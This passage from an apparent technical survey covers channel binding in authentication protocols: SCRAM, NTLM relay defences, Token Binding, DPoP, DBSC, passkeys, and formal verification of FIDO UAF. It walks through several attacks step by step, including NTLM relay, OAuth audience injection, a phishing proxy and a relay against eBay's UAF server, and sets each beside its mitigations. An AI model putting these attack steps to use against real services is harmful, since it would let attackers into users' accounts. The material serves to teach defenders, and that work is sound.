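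Molitor proposes that the server's first SCRAM message include a hash of its two lists, login methods and binding types. The client compares this with a hash of the lists it received. If Eve changes the hash to match her edited lists, the client computes its proof over her version of the message, and the server rejects the proof. Operators can therefore change their login methods without causing false alarms. The October 2025 version of the specification was still experimental.

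Eve can also cause a downgrade without changing the lists, by using TLS 1.3 with the client and TLS 1.2 with the server. The server then offers tls-unique and tls-server-end-point. The client can't use tls-unique on TLS 1.3, so it falls back to the weaker tls-server-end-point. *TLS Channel-Binding Downgrade Protection* (Molitor, March 2026) proposed adding the TLS version to the same SCRAM message.

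### What Manulis, Stebila and colleagues proved

A password-authenticated key exchange can prevent the offline guessing that SCRAM allows, because someone who takes part without knowing the password can test only about one guess per attempt. *Secure modular password authentication for the web using channel bindings* (Manulis, Stebila and colleagues, 2016) analyses three ways to combine this type of login with TLS. In each, both sides include an extra value in the login, which succeeds only if the two values match.

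| Value in the login | What the proof requires of TLS |
|---|---|
| The handshake transcript | Secrecy against an attacker who only listened to the handshake; certificates play no part |
| The server's certificate | Only the holder of the certificate's private key can complete the handshake |
| The server's domain name | Certificates that reliably match domain names, and a working domain name system |

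In the first two designs, the login runs inside the TLS connection. In the third, the login runs first and produces a key, which the client then sends to the server through TLS.

Manulis and colleagues proved that an attacker who could break one of these combinations could also break either its TLS part or its login part. If both parts are secure and there are |D| possible passwords, the attacker's chance of success after n attempts is proportional to n/|D|, plus a negligible amount. With 100 attempts and a million passwords, that is roughly one in 10,000.

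The proof assumes that every password is equally likely. People often choose common ones, so an attacker who tries those first will do better. The proof also excludes programming errors. Applications must either turn off TLS session resumption or repair it against the triple handshake attack. A cryptographic hash may replace the transcript, though tls-unique is too short for this. The result doesn't cover SCRAM because SCRAM allows offline guessing.

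The method needs no change to TLS. Manulis and colleagues built a Firefox extension that completed the login in about 300 milliseconds. The extension used the server's certificate because Firefox let extensions access the certificate but not the Finished message.

### Binding a network login to its tunnel

EAP's tunnelled logins need the same protection against the relay attack that Asokan and colleagues described. In *The Compound Authentication Binding Problem*, Puthenkulam, Lortz and colleagues (2003) proposed a final step, after all the inner logins, in which both sides compute a MAC from the keys of the tunnel and the inner logins. Both sides also derive the session keys from the same material.

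| Party in the relay attack | Tunnel key | Inner login's key |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's phone | No | Yes |
| Attacker | Yes | No |
| Server | Yes | Yes |

Neither the phone nor the attacker can produce the MAC, so the server rejects the connection.

Hoeper and Chen (2010) reported that most tunnelled logins were still open to man-in-the-middle attacks despite cryptographic binding and other countermeasures. These included widely used protocols such as PEAP and EAP-FAST.

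The design works only if the inner login supplies a secret key. Many of the older methods that operators wanted to put in tunnels, including plain passwords and one-time codes, don't produce one. With those methods, the MAC depends only on the tunnel key, which the attacker has. An operator who keeps such a method must make sure the client never uses the same credential outside the tunnel.

Binding with a key that the server shares with access points also leaves the client open to attack. In 2013 Sam Hartman, Margaret Wasserman and Dacheng Zhang described an attacker who poses as the server in the client's tunnel and as an access point to the real server. After the inner login, the real server sends that login's session key to the attacker, who can then compute a MAC that the client accepts. They recommended binding with a second key, which EAP methods derive but never send to the access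 point.

### Proving a certificate inside an existing connection

Some applications need to prove a certificate after the TLS handshake has finished, for instance when a user opens a restricted page. RFC 9261, *Exported Authenticators in TLS* (2022), lets either side do this without another handshake. The receiver can send a request containing a value that is unique on that connection, and for a client's certificate it must do so. The other side replies with a certificate, a signature and a Finished message. The signature covers:

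```
(byte 0x20, repeated 64 times)
|| "Exported Authenticator"
|| (byte 0x00)
|| Hash(Handshake Context || request || Certificate)
```

The handshake context here is an exporter value, with different labels for client and server. The Finished message is a MAC keyed with another exporter value. If Eve forwards the proof to another connection, the receiver there has a different handshake context, so the signature doesn't verify.

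A side that has no suitable certificate can return a Finished message alone. This shows that the refusal came from the other end of the connection, but the application must still treat that side as unauthenticated. TLS does not record whether the other side proved a certificate or refused, so the application must keep track of the certificates it has accepted. If a server proves two certificates separately, each proof is valid for the connection, but neither proof covers the other.

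### Optional binding on Windows networks

Optional binding has left Windows networks open to relay attacks. NTLM, an old Windows challenge-response login, is still in use. Microsoft's *Mitigating NTLM Relay Attacks by Default* (2024) describes the usual attack. The attacker gets a victim's computer to log in to a machine he controls, then forwards that login to a server he wants to enter. Attackers have triggered the victim's login through flaws in Outlook, in a Windows remote procedure service and in automatic proxy configuration. The targets were the mail server Exchange, AD CS (the Windows service that issues certificates) and LDAP (the protocol for querying the network's directory of users).

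Microsoft can fix each flaw that triggers an unwanted login, but new ones may appear. Protecting the target servers stops a forwarded login no matter how the attacker obtained it. Microsoft calls this Extended Protection for Authentication. SpecterOps' *Less Praying More Relaying* (2025) explains that the client's NTLM response can include a channel binding value, the name of the intended service, or both. The response's cryptographic proof covers these fields, and the server checks one or both.

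An administrator can turn the protection off, allow it or require it. The result of a relay depends on that setting and on the client:

| Server setting | Relayed login from a modern Windows client | Relayed login without the binding fields |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Accepted | Accepted |
| When supported | Rejected | Accepted |
| Required | Rejected | Rejected |

Modern clients normally include the fields even when they have no TLS connection to bind to. The server can infer from the empty value that the client supports the protection, so the middle setting stops the most common relays. NTLMv1, the older version of the protocol, lacks these fields. Positive Technologies' *Changes in NTLM relay in Windows Server 2025* (2026) reports research showing that Server 2025 no longer generates NTLMv1 responses for logins between domains, which removes one way around the middle setting.

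Even at its strictest setting, Extended Protection covers HTTPS but not plain HTTP if an administrator turns it on in the management window of IIS, Microsoft's web server. Some companies offer the AD CS web page over both. An attacker can then forward the login to the HTTP version, even though the administrator sees the protection as switched on. SpecterOps explains that covering plain HTTP requires a manual change to the site's configuration file.

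Microsoft has made Extended Protection the default on several servers. An Exchange 2019 update turned it on in February 2024, and Windows Server 2025 did the same for AD CS later that year, at the middle setting. For LDAP, Microsoft's 2024 article describes channel binding as on by default at "When Supported", but TrustedSec's *LDAP Channel Binding and LDAP Signing* reports that it remains off until an administrator sets it.

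The confusion may come from LDAP signing, a separate protection for the messages that follow a login. Windows Server 2025 requires signing by default, according to *LDAP Channel Binding and LDAP Signing Requirements* (LaPietra, 2019), a Microsoft article since updated to cover that version. Administrators should set both signing and channel binding explicitly.

Compatibility is still the main obstacle. Microsoft (2025) warned in September that requiring signing or Extended Protection for Windows file sharing could break older systems and third-party software.

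### What bound logins would have shown at jabber.ru

Channel binding is designed for attacks like the interception of jabber.ru in 2023. According to Snikket's *On the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023), somebody read and re-encrypted the chat service's traffic for at least 90 days, and possibly six months. The attacker controlled a point on the network in front of the server, and so could pass the checks of Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, and obtain valid certificates for the service's domain names. Users' programs accepted these certificates. The operator discovered the attack after one of the certificates expired.

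If users had logged in using SCRAM with channel binding, either tls-exporter or tls-server-end-point, the first login through the attacker's machine would have failed. The failure would not have shown who was responsible, but the operator could have compared the certificate a user received with the one on the server.

*Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident, part 2* says that channel binding protects a login only if the client refuses any login method that doesn't use it. Otherwise the attacker could have offered only PLAIN and collected the passwords. The article adds that binding a user's login doesn't protect the links between chat servers. It recommends end-to-end encryption as the first priority because that also protects messages from a dishonest server operator.

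### How many systems use it

Published evidence on adoption consists mostly of impressions from people who test or run these systems, not measured rates. TrustedSec reports very low adoption of LDAP channel binding and signing in the Windows networks it assesses, and many of the organisations had not begun to log the clients that would fail if these protections were required. SpecterOps has seen both protections more often on LDAP over the past five years. But its testers had not yet found Extended Protection required on the database behind Microsoft's device management system, which gained support for it only in December 2024. Both firms see the networks of customers who pay for a test, so neither account is based on a random sample.

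In XMPP, the jabber.ru attack seems to have encouraged adoption of channel binding. Snikket announced that its next server release would turn it on by default. Unredacted, which runs another chat service, wrote in *What we're doing in response to the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023) that it planned to add support. Conversations now has a setting that always requires channel binding, and it turns that setting on automatically for the services conversations.im and quicksy.im.

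PostgreSQL has supported SCRAM with channel binding since version 11. Introducing it raised compatibility problems, and Paquier discussed in *Allowing SSL connection of v11 client to v10 server* how a client with binding should connect to a server without it. The standard client library still defaults to "prefer", which uses binding if the server offers it and otherwise connects without it. Counting the clients that support binding would therefore overestimate how many are protected, because only those set to `channel_binding=require` refuse to connect without it.

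### Support, report, require

An operator should first add support on both sides without rejecting anyone. Servers offer bound and unbound methods, and clients choose the bound one whenever they can. The operator should also check for settings that turn the protection off. Microsoft's *Extended Protection for Authentication* describes a Windows registry value, SuppressExtendedProtection, that disables it on a client. An administrator may have set this years ago to get one old server working.

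The server should then report each login that would fail if binding were required. For LDAP, TrustedSec recommends choosing "When Supported" and turning on diagnostic logging. Event 3074 records a client whose binding value would have failed the check, and event 3075 records a client that sent no value. Both include the client's network address, so the administrator can find the machine and update it. TrustedSec considers 30 days of logs sufficient, although this could miss a program that runs only once a quarter.

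Once the causes of the remaining failures are known, the operator can require binding. A SCRAM server that will never accept an unbound login must offer only the PLUS methods. Clients need a matching setting and must refuse PLAIN. Old devices that can't comply, such as some printers, should get separate accounts with few privileges, or a separate server, so that the exception doesn't extend to everyone. On Windows, TrustedSec advises requiring channel binding and signing one at a time, which makes it easier to find the cause of a problem.

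### False alarms and attacks

Once binding is compulsory, a mistake in the software and a go-between can cause the same error. The pattern of failures helps to tell them apart:

| Observation | More likely a false alarm | More likely an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The binding value is missing | An old client has never sent one | A client that normally sends one has stopped |
| The value is wrong | Failures began with a new proxy, TLS library or certificate | Nothing changed at either end |
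| The client sends y | The server began offering PLUS after the client read its list | The server has offered PLUS throughout |
| Failures affect some users | They all have the same program version | They have different programs but share a network |
| The client received an unfamiliar certificate | It belongs to a known company proxy | Nobody responsible for the server requested it |

No single row is conclusive. At jabber.ru the attacker sat in front of the server, so failures would have affected users on every network and looked like a server fault. The operator can test for this by running the same client on the server itself. If the login fails there too, a software or configuration error is likely. If it succeeds there but fails from outside, the operator should compare the certificates at the two ends. Matching certificates do not rule out an attack, because the attacker may have stolen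 the private key.

Windows records a binding failure as an ordinary failed login (event 4625), even when the password was correct. SpecterOps notes that the failure does not increase the account's count of wrong passwords, which helps distinguish it from a mistyped password. Until someone finds the cause, the operator should keep binding required and tell users not to reinstall the program or switch to an unbound login.

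## Binding when a proxy ends the encrypted connection

A login bound to tls-exporter can fail even without an attacker, because on much of the web the client's encrypted connection ends at a proxy and never reaches the application. A load balancer may decrypt requests and share them among several servers. A content delivery network (CDN) decrypts them at data centres close to users so that it can store copies of pages and block attacks. On the user's side, a company may run an inspection proxy that decrypts staff traffic to look for malware. The proxy presents certificates from an authority that the company has installed on its computers.

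A login through a CDN uses two TLS connections with different keys:

| Connection | tls-exporter value | Who can compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser to CDN | 9d41… | Browser and CDN |
| CDN to application | 52e0… | CDN and application |

These are the values from Eve's attack on the SCRAM login, and the application would reject the honest user for the same reason. The operator has authorised the CDN to decrypt the traffic, but the binding values don't show that.

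### Working around the proxy

The proxy can pass the binding value to the application in a header. It must add this header to every request, because many users may share one connection between the proxy and the application. The proxy must also delete any header of the same name that a client sends, and the application must refuse requests that bypass the proxy. Otherwise an attacker can write the victim's value into the header. This method doesn't work for a company's inspection proxy, because the website's operator has no arrangement with it.

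A login program can instead bind to the certificate with tls-server-end-point, if the application knows which certificate the proxy presented. An inspection proxy presents its own certificate, so this login fails through one too. Web pages can't use either value directly, since browsers don't let a page's scripts read the TLS certificate or exporter.

The remaining choice is to sign something that passes through the proxy unchanged, such as the site's name, the address of the request or a challenge from the application. Most recent web standards do this, partly because an earlier attempt to bind web logins to TLS failed.

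### Token Binding

After a login, a website usually gives the browser a cookie, a string the browser sends back with every later request. An ordinary cookie is a bearer token, which means anyone who holds it can use it. A thief who copies the cookie doesn't have to log in, however strong the login was.

Google first addressed this in Chrome with Channel ID, which used a separate key for each site. According to *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a discussion among Chrome's developers, no other company implemented it, and attempts to standardise it led to Token Binding. Popov, Nystroem and colleagues (2018), in *The Token Binding Protocol Version 1.0*, also known as RFC 8471, specified the protocol:

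1. The browser creates a key pair for each server, if possible inside a security chip that never releases the private key.
2. On every TLS connection to that server, the browser signs 34 bytes: one for the type of binding, one for the kind of key, and a 32-byte exporter value with the label "EXPORTER-Token-Binding".
3. The server puts the public key, or a hash of it, into the cookie.
4. When the cookie comes back, the server checks that the browser has proved possession of the same key on the current connection.

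A thief with the cookie lacks the private key and can't reuse a signature copied from the victim's connection, because the thief's connection has a different exporter value. The key lasts until the user clears it, so the cookie still works when the browser reconnects.

RFC 8472 added a TLS extension for negotiating the Token Binding protocol. In RFC 8473, Popov and others applied the protocol to cookies and to logins through another company. In such a login, the browser can prove to the company which key it uses with the destination site, and the company can then issue a token bound to that key.

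In August 2018, two months before these standards came out, Harper (2018) announced in *Intent to Remove* that Chrome would remove its support. Chrome had never turned the feature on by default, and fewer than 0.01% of its secure requests had tried to use it. Edge was the only other browser that supported it. Harper said low adoption was only part of the reason. The Chrome team saw little security benefit, because malware on the user's computer was outside its threat model and there were better defences against malicious scripts in web pages. The team also expected a lot of maintenance work and compatibility problems. Browser extensions and debugging proxies, for instance, rely on copying cookies and using them elsewhere.

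Several identity and security specialists objected. Brian Campbell of Ping Identity, a company that sells login systems, pointed out that ordinary users had no reason to turn on an experimental setting, so the usage figure was weak evidence of demand. He and his colleague David Waite also worried that if several applications accept the same cookie, an attacker who breaks into one can use its visitors' cookies at the others. Harper replied that a proxy in front of the applications could exchange the cookie for a different token for each one, which would also protect people whose browsers lacked Token Binding.

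Harper's solution works for an operator who controls all the applications and can redesign their logins. Token Binding would have been a general mechanism that users didn't have to notice. A proxy could still end TLS if it checked the signature and passed the key's identifier to the application. In 2020 Waite said that DPoP, one of Token Binding's replacements, was inferior to it but was the best that browsers could offer at the time.

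### Tokens bound to a client certificate

Many applications use OAuth, in which an authorization server gives a program, called the client, an access token for somebody's data. The client presents the token to the server that holds the data. RFC 8705, published in 2020, binds the token to the client's TLS certificate by including a SHA-256 hash of that certificate in the token. When the client connects, it signs the TLS transcript with its private key, and the data server compares the hash of the certificate from the handshake with the hash in the token.

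The token works only with the private key, but it isn't limited to one connection or request. A thief who obtains both can use them anywhere that accepts the token.

If a proxy ends the TLS connection, it has to verify the client's certificate and pass it to the server behind it. RFC 9440 defines a header for this and requires the proxy to remove any copies of that header from incoming requests. Certificate-bound tokens suit programs that run on servers, such as those banks use to exchange account data. They are awkward in browsers because, as Waite complained, installing a certificate is technical and works differently in each browser.

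### Signing each request with DPoP

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, doesn't depend on TLS certificates. RFC 9449 standardised it in 2023. The client creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the access token. With every request, the client sends the token and a new signed proof containing these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `jwk` | The client's public key |
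| `htm` | The HTTP method, such as GET or POST |
| `htu` | The address of the request, without the query string |
| `iat` | The time at which the client made the proof |
| `jti` | An identifier that is different for each proof |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token |
| `nonce` | A value from the server, if the server requires one |

A CDN can forward all of this unchanged. The application must compare `htu` with its public address, since the proxy may use a different address internally.

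The proof doesn't cover the body of the request. Suppose a client sends a request to pay £10 to `https://api.example.com/payments`, and an attacker has taken over the proxy that decrypts it. The attacker can stop the request, change the body to pay himself £1,000 and forward it with the original proof. The proof still passes because the method, address, time and token are still correct. An application that needs protection from its own proxy has to require a signature over the body as well.

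Someone who copies a complete request can also try to repeat it. The server can detect the repeat by recording each `jti` until the proof is too old to accept. A malicious script running in the client could use the key to make proofs dated in the future and send them to an attacker. A server that requires a fresh nonce will reject these proofs, because the script couldn't have known the nonce in advance.

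### When the attacker chooses the recipient's name

Some OAuth clients log in to the authorization server with a signed statement instead of a password. The statement includes a recipient field, `aud`, which should prevent a server that receives it from using it at another server. In 2025 researchers at the University of Stuttgart published an attack that bypasses this protection, called audience injection. The draft standard *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack and its remedies.

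The client uses the same signing key with an honest server and with one that Eve runs. Eve's server publishes these settings:

```
"issuer":         "https://attacker.com"
"token_endpoint": "https://honest.com/token"
```

The token endpoint is the address from which a client requests access tokens, and Eve has listed the honest server's. She also gives the client the same client identifier as it has there, which is easy because the identifier isn't secret. The attack then takes three steps:

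1. The client logs in at another of Eve's addresses, such as the one for cancelling tokens.
2. Many standards allow or encourage clients to name the server by its token endpoint, even when they send the statement somewhere else. The client therefore signs a statement whose recipient is `https://honest.com/token` and sends it to Eve.
3. Eve forwards the statement to the honest server, which finds its own address in `aud`, a valid signature and the right client identifier.

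Eve can now pose as the client. If a user then authorises the honest client, Eve can get the access token. DPoP doesn't prevent this, because she requests the token as the client and can supply her own key.

Lowe repaired the Needham-Schroeder protocol by adding a name. This statement already names its recipient, but the client took that name from the party it was supposed to identify. Würtele and colleagues recommend using the server's issuer identifier instead, after checking that it matches the location of the settings. A client can also use the exact address it sends the statement to. Whichever value the client uses must be the only recipient listed, because a server may accept a statement that lists it among several.

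Some authorization servers accept only their token endpoint as the recipient, so their clients should use a different signing key with each server. FAPI 2.0, a set of OAuth rules for banking and other sensitive uses, adopted the issuer identifier as the recipient in its final version in February 2025. A revision of RFC 7523, the standard for these statements, describes the same rule. The draft by Würtele and colleagues will update RFC 7523 and five other OAuth standards if the IETF approves it.

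### Device Bound Session Credentials

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) returns to the problem of stolen cookies. The browser creates a key for each login session, usually in a security chip, and the server issues a cookie that soon expires. To renew it, the browser has to prove that it still has the key. In the example in Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, the cookie lasts ten minutes, and renewal works as follows:

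1. The browser holds back a request whose cookie has expired and contacts the server's refresh address.
2. The server replies with a challenge.
3. The browser signs the challenge and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and issues another ten-minute cookie. The browser then sends the original request.

In W3C's draft web standard *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), the signature covers the challenge, the refresh address, the time, the public key and the session identifier. It doesn't cover any TLS value, so it stays valid when a CDN ends the TLS connection. The short-lived cookie is still a bearer token, so a thief can use it until it expires.

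DBSC does not stop malware that stays on the user's computer, because the malware can request signatures from the security chip. If an attacker controls the browser during registration, the session may be tied to the attacker's key from the start. DBSC is meant to force malware to act on the victim's own machine, where it should be easier to detect. In 2018 the Chrome team treated malware as a reason to drop Token Binding.

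Chrome's developers decided to release DBSC in February 2026. They argued in Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* (2026) that it has an advantage over Token Binding because it works in the application rather than inside TLS. Firefox and Safari had not taken a position. W3C's technical reviewers warned that a design tailored to Google's current partners would be harder to adapt later.

Its status differs between platforms:

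| Platform | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chrome on Windows | Public release in spring; on by default for Google Workspace users since May |
| Chrome on macOS | Gradual release, still under way in September |
| Edge | A trial expired in October 2025, with no public release date found |
| Firefox and Safari | No position when Chrome decided to release it |

Two Google sources give different Chrome versions for the Windows release. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* gives Chrome 145, while *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) gives Chrome 146. The latter also reports a significant reduction in session theft at Google but includes no figure.

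Report URI, a web security service, has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September. Helme (2026) reports in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* that 67.7% of the service's active sessions were using it three weeks later. Most of the service's users are developers and security professionals, so other sites may see a different share.

Helme's *Everything I Learned Shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* (DBSC) describes faults that left sessions unprotected without causing an error. Report URI originally stored the key's details with the rest of the session data. Right after a login, the browser registered its key while loading the next page. Sometimes the page request saved last and overwrote the session data with an older copy that lacked the key's details. The server then treated the browser as one that didn't support DBSC and accepted the cookie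 alone. Report URI now stores the key's details separately.

Another fault logged out legitimate users. In one case, the browser sent another request with the old cookie 205 milliseconds into a renewal that took 1,235 milliseconds. The server treated the old cookie as stolen and ended the session. The fault rarely appeared in testing because a renewal takes only a few milliseconds on a developer's machine. The server now accepts the previous cookie until its normal expiry.

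Helme's library doesn't check the refresh address in the signed proof. When each session has its own key, another site can't easily obtain a proof that would pass. But the W3C draft lets related sites share a key, so that a login at one protects the other. If one of those sites were malicious, it could give the browser the other site's challenge to sign. The refresh address would then show that the proof was meant for a different site, so a server that shares keys should check it.

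### Passkeys and the site's name

A passkey is a key pair that replaces a password, and WebAuthn is the web standard through which sites use it. The site sends a challenge, and the user's device signs a hash of the site's domain name together with a hash of data from the browser. That data includes the challenge and the site's origin, such as `https://mail.example.com`. The browser fills in the origin, so a fake page can't change it. The browser offers a passkey only to the domain the user created it for.

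All of this works through a CDN, because the user and the application both know the site's name. But the signature doesn't identify the connection, so a passkey login would still work if it were forwarded by an attacker with a false certificate for the real name, like the one at jabber.ru. Earlier versions of WebAuthn had an optional field for the browser's Token Binding key, which would have exposed the attacker because the attacker's connection to the site used a different key. The latest version only reserves the field's name.

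A passkey also doesn't protect the cookie that the site issues after sign-in. The FIDO Alliance's *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025) therefore presents DBSC and DPoP as additions to passkeys.

### What a phishing proxy can reuse

Suppose Eve registers `mail-example.net`, gets a valid certificate for it and sends the link to a user of `mail.example.com`. Her proxy fetches each page from the real site and shows it to the user. What she can reuse depends on the proof that the user sends:

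| Proof | What Eve receives | What she can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The password itself | She can log in until the user changes it, and try it at other sites |
| One-time code | A code that soon expires | One login, if she forwards it in time |
| Passkey | No valid signature, because the browser finds no passkey for her domain | Nothing |
| DPoP token that a client sends to her address | The token and a proof naming her address | Nothing at the real service, if it checks the proof |
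| Bearer cookie stolen after login | The cookie | The user's whole session, until it expires or the site cancels it |

If the user logs in with a password and a one-time code, Eve gets the cookie too, because the real site sends it through her proxy once the login succeeds. A passkey stops her before that point, unless the site lets the user fall back to a password.

DPoP protects a token only if the honest client's key was used to obtain it. If Eve relays the login and requests the token herself, she can bind it to her own key. DBSC has the same limitation, because the site's offer to register a key goes to Eve's proxy. She can register her own key or ignore the offer and keep an ordinary cookie. If the user logs in at the real site and malware copies the cookie later, DBSC ensures that the thief can use it only for the few minutes before it expires.

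A designer should bind each proof to the narrowest context that both real endpoints can see. A mail program that connects directly to its server can use the TLS connection. A browser and an application behind a CDN don't share a TLS connection, so they have to use the site's name, the request's address and a fresh challenge. Each endpoint must also get these values from a source the attacker doesn't control, which the clients in the audience injection attack failed to do.

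## Testing whether a binding holds

A login works for honest users even if its binding is broken, so ordinary testing won't reveal the fault. A tester can forward a login and see it fail, but an attacker can combine messages from any number of sessions, in far more ways than anyone can try by hand. Reviewers therefore use a program to search a simplified model of the protocol for attacks, then try any they find on the real software.

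### Writing the property and listing the secrets

The reviewer first lists what the two sides must agree on. For a bound login, this includes the challenge, the server's name, and each side's random value and Diffie-Hellman secret from the TLS connection. The reviewer then checks that whenever the server accepts a login, exactly one client run matches it on all of these values. This property is Lowe's injective agreement. Golaszewski, Sherman and colleagues (2025) tested a login standard against it in *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional*.

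They checked the property from each side separately, because a client can rely on having just chosen a fresh secret, but the server can't tell whether a client has reused an old one. The property also has to fit the information each side has. Sardar (2025) suggests that attested TLS, in which a server proves what software it runs, can't meet Lowe's weak agreement. Weak agreement requires the server to identify the client, which it doesn't do in most TLS connections.

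The reviewer then lists every secret the protocol relies on and decides which ones the attacker may have. Rerunning the model with each secret leaked in turn is worthwhile. For example, a login bound to tls-server-end-point passes until the attacker has the server's private key.

### Searching the model and reading the trace

Three programs are commonly used for this work. ProVerif turns the protocol into logical rules and checks whether the attacker can reach a forbidden result. Tamarin describes each step as a rule that changes the state of the whole system. CPSA, the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, starts from one party's run and lists every essentially different way the rest of the network could have produced the messages that party received. If CPSA finishes, its list is complete for that model.

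A formal model of a protocol must compute the binding value from the same inputs the protocol uses. In 2021 Feng and colleagues analysed the FIDO UAF login standard with ProVerif and represented each TLS channel by its own unique string, which is a perfect channel binding. The bindings in the standard identify only one endpoint, so the model could not reveal any problem caused by this limitation.

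If the property fails, the program prints a trace listing the attack's messages in order. The reviewer finds the first message that reaches someone other than its intended recipient, then works out which missing value would have made the actual recipient reject it. CPSA's diagrams help because a dashed arrow marks each place where the attacker may have altered or redirected a message.

To reproduce the attack, the reviewer runs a real client and a real server with a go-between program in the middle. These tests cover the main ways to move a bound login:

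| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Honest login on a direct connection | Accepted |
| Login forwarded unchanged to another connection | Rejected |
| Forwarded login with the binding value replaced by the one the server expects | Rejected |
| Forwarded login with the binding value removed | Rejected |
| Login forwarded between two connections with the same client and server | Rejected, if the binding is meant to identify the connection |

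The first test matters as much as the others, since a server that rejects everybody would pass the rest.

These programs normally use symbolic models, which assume perfect cryptography, so the 2015 ProVerif study missed the weakness of tls-unique's short hash. Symbolic models also leave out the implementation's source code, its random number generator and the setting where it is installed. The reviewer has to check each of these separately, and the first case below includes a fault that the researchers found only by reading the code.

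### The bindings in FIDO UAF

FIDO UAF (Universal Authentication Framework) replaces passwords with signatures from a device, such as a phone, that the user unlocks with a PIN or fingerprint. It is older than WebAuthn, the standard that passkeys use. The FIDO Alliance listed 508 certified implementations in September 2025.

The server sends a challenge and an application identifier, `appId`. The client hashes them with some other data, and the device signs the hash:

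```
final_challenge = Hash(appId, challenge, facetId, tlsData)
```

The `facetId` lists the identities for which the registration is valid. The optional `tlsData` field carries the channel binding, which can be the client's Token Binding key, the client's key from the older Channel ID scheme, the server's certificate, or a hash of that certificate. Each of these identifies the client or the server rather than the connection between them.

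Golaszewski and colleagues modelled all four in CPSA, together with an unbound login and one bound to tls-exporter, which UAF does not support. Their attacker runs a UAF server of his own and can fake the `appId`. The table gives the results from the server's side, which were the same for registering a device and for logging in with it:

| Binding | TLS 1.2 in RSA mode | TLS 1.2 with Diffie-Hellman | TLS 1.3 |
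|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Token Binding key | Fails | Fails | Not modelled |
| Channel ID key | Fails | Fails | Not modelled |
| Hash of the server's certificate | Fails | Holds | Not modelled |
| Server's certificate | Fails | Holds | Not modelled |
| tls-exporter | Not modelled | Not modelled | Holds |

Every model passed from the client's side, including the unbound one, because the client can check the server through TLS. A reviewer who looked only from that side would have missed the problem with the unbound model.

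Several of the failures depend on the list of secrets. In RSA mode, the server can't assume that the client's secret is fresh or that the attacker doesn't know it. In the model for Token Binding, the server also can't assume that the client's key is safe or belongs to one connection. This is a harsh test, because a go-between who lacks that key has to use a different one, which the server can notice. The two certificate bindings passed with Diffie-Hellman because every model assumes that the honest server's private key has not leaked.

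### Three weaknesses and an attack on eBay's server

Golaszewski and colleagues trace the problem to three decisions in the standard. The first was to make binding optional, so a certified product can leave it out. FIDO did this partly because many clients did not support Channel ID or Token Binding, and partly because of proxies.

A server might also accept a value that belongs to another channel. The standard allows this so that people behind a company's inspection proxy can still log in. But the server can't reliably distinguish the company's proxy from an attacker's, so if it accepts both, the binding doesn't protect it.

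The third weakness is that the bindings cover an endpoint and not the TLS session. Suppose a client has two sessions open with an investment bank and places one trade in each. An attacker might swap the two challenges and their signed answers, changing the order of the trades. Golaszewski and colleagues present this only as a possibility, and a counter that some devices include in their signatures could interfere with the attack. CPSA found this kind of confusion between sessions with the certificate bindings in RSA mode, but not with Diffie-Hellman, so there is less evidence for this weakness than for the other two.

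The attack was tested in practice on eBay's open-source UAF server, which FIDO had certified and which lacks channel binding. The test used a custom client with simulated devices and a malicious server between the client and eBay's server. In this setup, the attacker controls a subdomain of the real site, and the user is willing to connect to it.

1. The user starts to register a device with the attacker. The attacker starts a registration at the real server and passes that server's challenge to the user.
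2. The device creates a key pair and signs a statement that covers the challenge. The attacker forwards the statement, and the real server registers the device.
3. The user later logs in at the attacker's server. The attacker starts a login at the real server and again passes on the challenge.
4. The device signs the challenge, the attacker forwards the signature, and the real server lets him in.

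UAF expects users to log in some other way, such as with a password, before they register a device. An attacker adding a device to someone's existing account would have to get past that step too. If the user has already registered the device at the real site, the attacker may need only the last two steps.

The source code contained a worse fault. eBay's server verified the device's signature but did not check the contents of the final challenge, so a client that added a binding value would have gained no protection. CPSA could not have found this fault because the fault is in the program, not the protocol.

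The researchers reported the attack to the project's maintainers in August 2023 but never got a reply, and eBay seems to have abandoned the code. The attack shows that certification did not guarantee a safe login, but it does not show how many other certified products are vulnerable to it.

The repair they verified makes binding compulsory, rejects any value the server can't verify, and uses tls-exporter over TLS 1.3. CPSA found only honest runs in this version. A variant in which the server also binds the challenge passed the same tests, and they recommend it because it makes clear which session a challenge belongs to. With either version, logins by honest users behind a proxy would fail.

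### Attestation evidence

Attested TLS has a similar problem with a different kind of proof. A hospital might want to send patient records to a cloud computer only if it runs an approved program and the cloud company can't read its memory. Some processors offer this through a trusted execution environment, which isolates part of memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

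*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains how such a machine proves its state. The machine produces a report that describes itself and the software inside the protected environment, and signs the report with an attestation key. The chip's maker vouches for that key with a chain of certificates. The signed report, called the attestation evidence, also has a free field that the protected software can fill with any value.

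The evidence shows that a genuine machine somewhere runs the approved program, but not that this machine is at the other end of the client's connection. Designers try to add that link by putting a value from the connection into the evidence's free field. The machine can sign the evidence before, during or after the TLS handshake.

### Diversion to another genuine machine

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed Intel's RA-TLS, which creates the evidence before the handshake, and an IETF draft that creates it during the handshake. Both send the evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client learns what software the server runs, but it no longer checks the server's name.

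An attacker who can redirect traffic can therefore send the client to any machine that runs the same software in a protected environment. The machine may be in another data centre or belong to another company, and its evidence is genuine. An attacker who has broken into one such machine can redirect every client to it. A client can prevent this by checking both the evidence and an ordinary certificate for the server's name.

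### Seven values and three levels of binding

Later work looked at relay attacks, in which the client does not reach a genuine machine. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) listed seven values that designers had put or might put into the free field during a handshake. Their paper of the same name was accepted at ESORICS 2026, a security conference.

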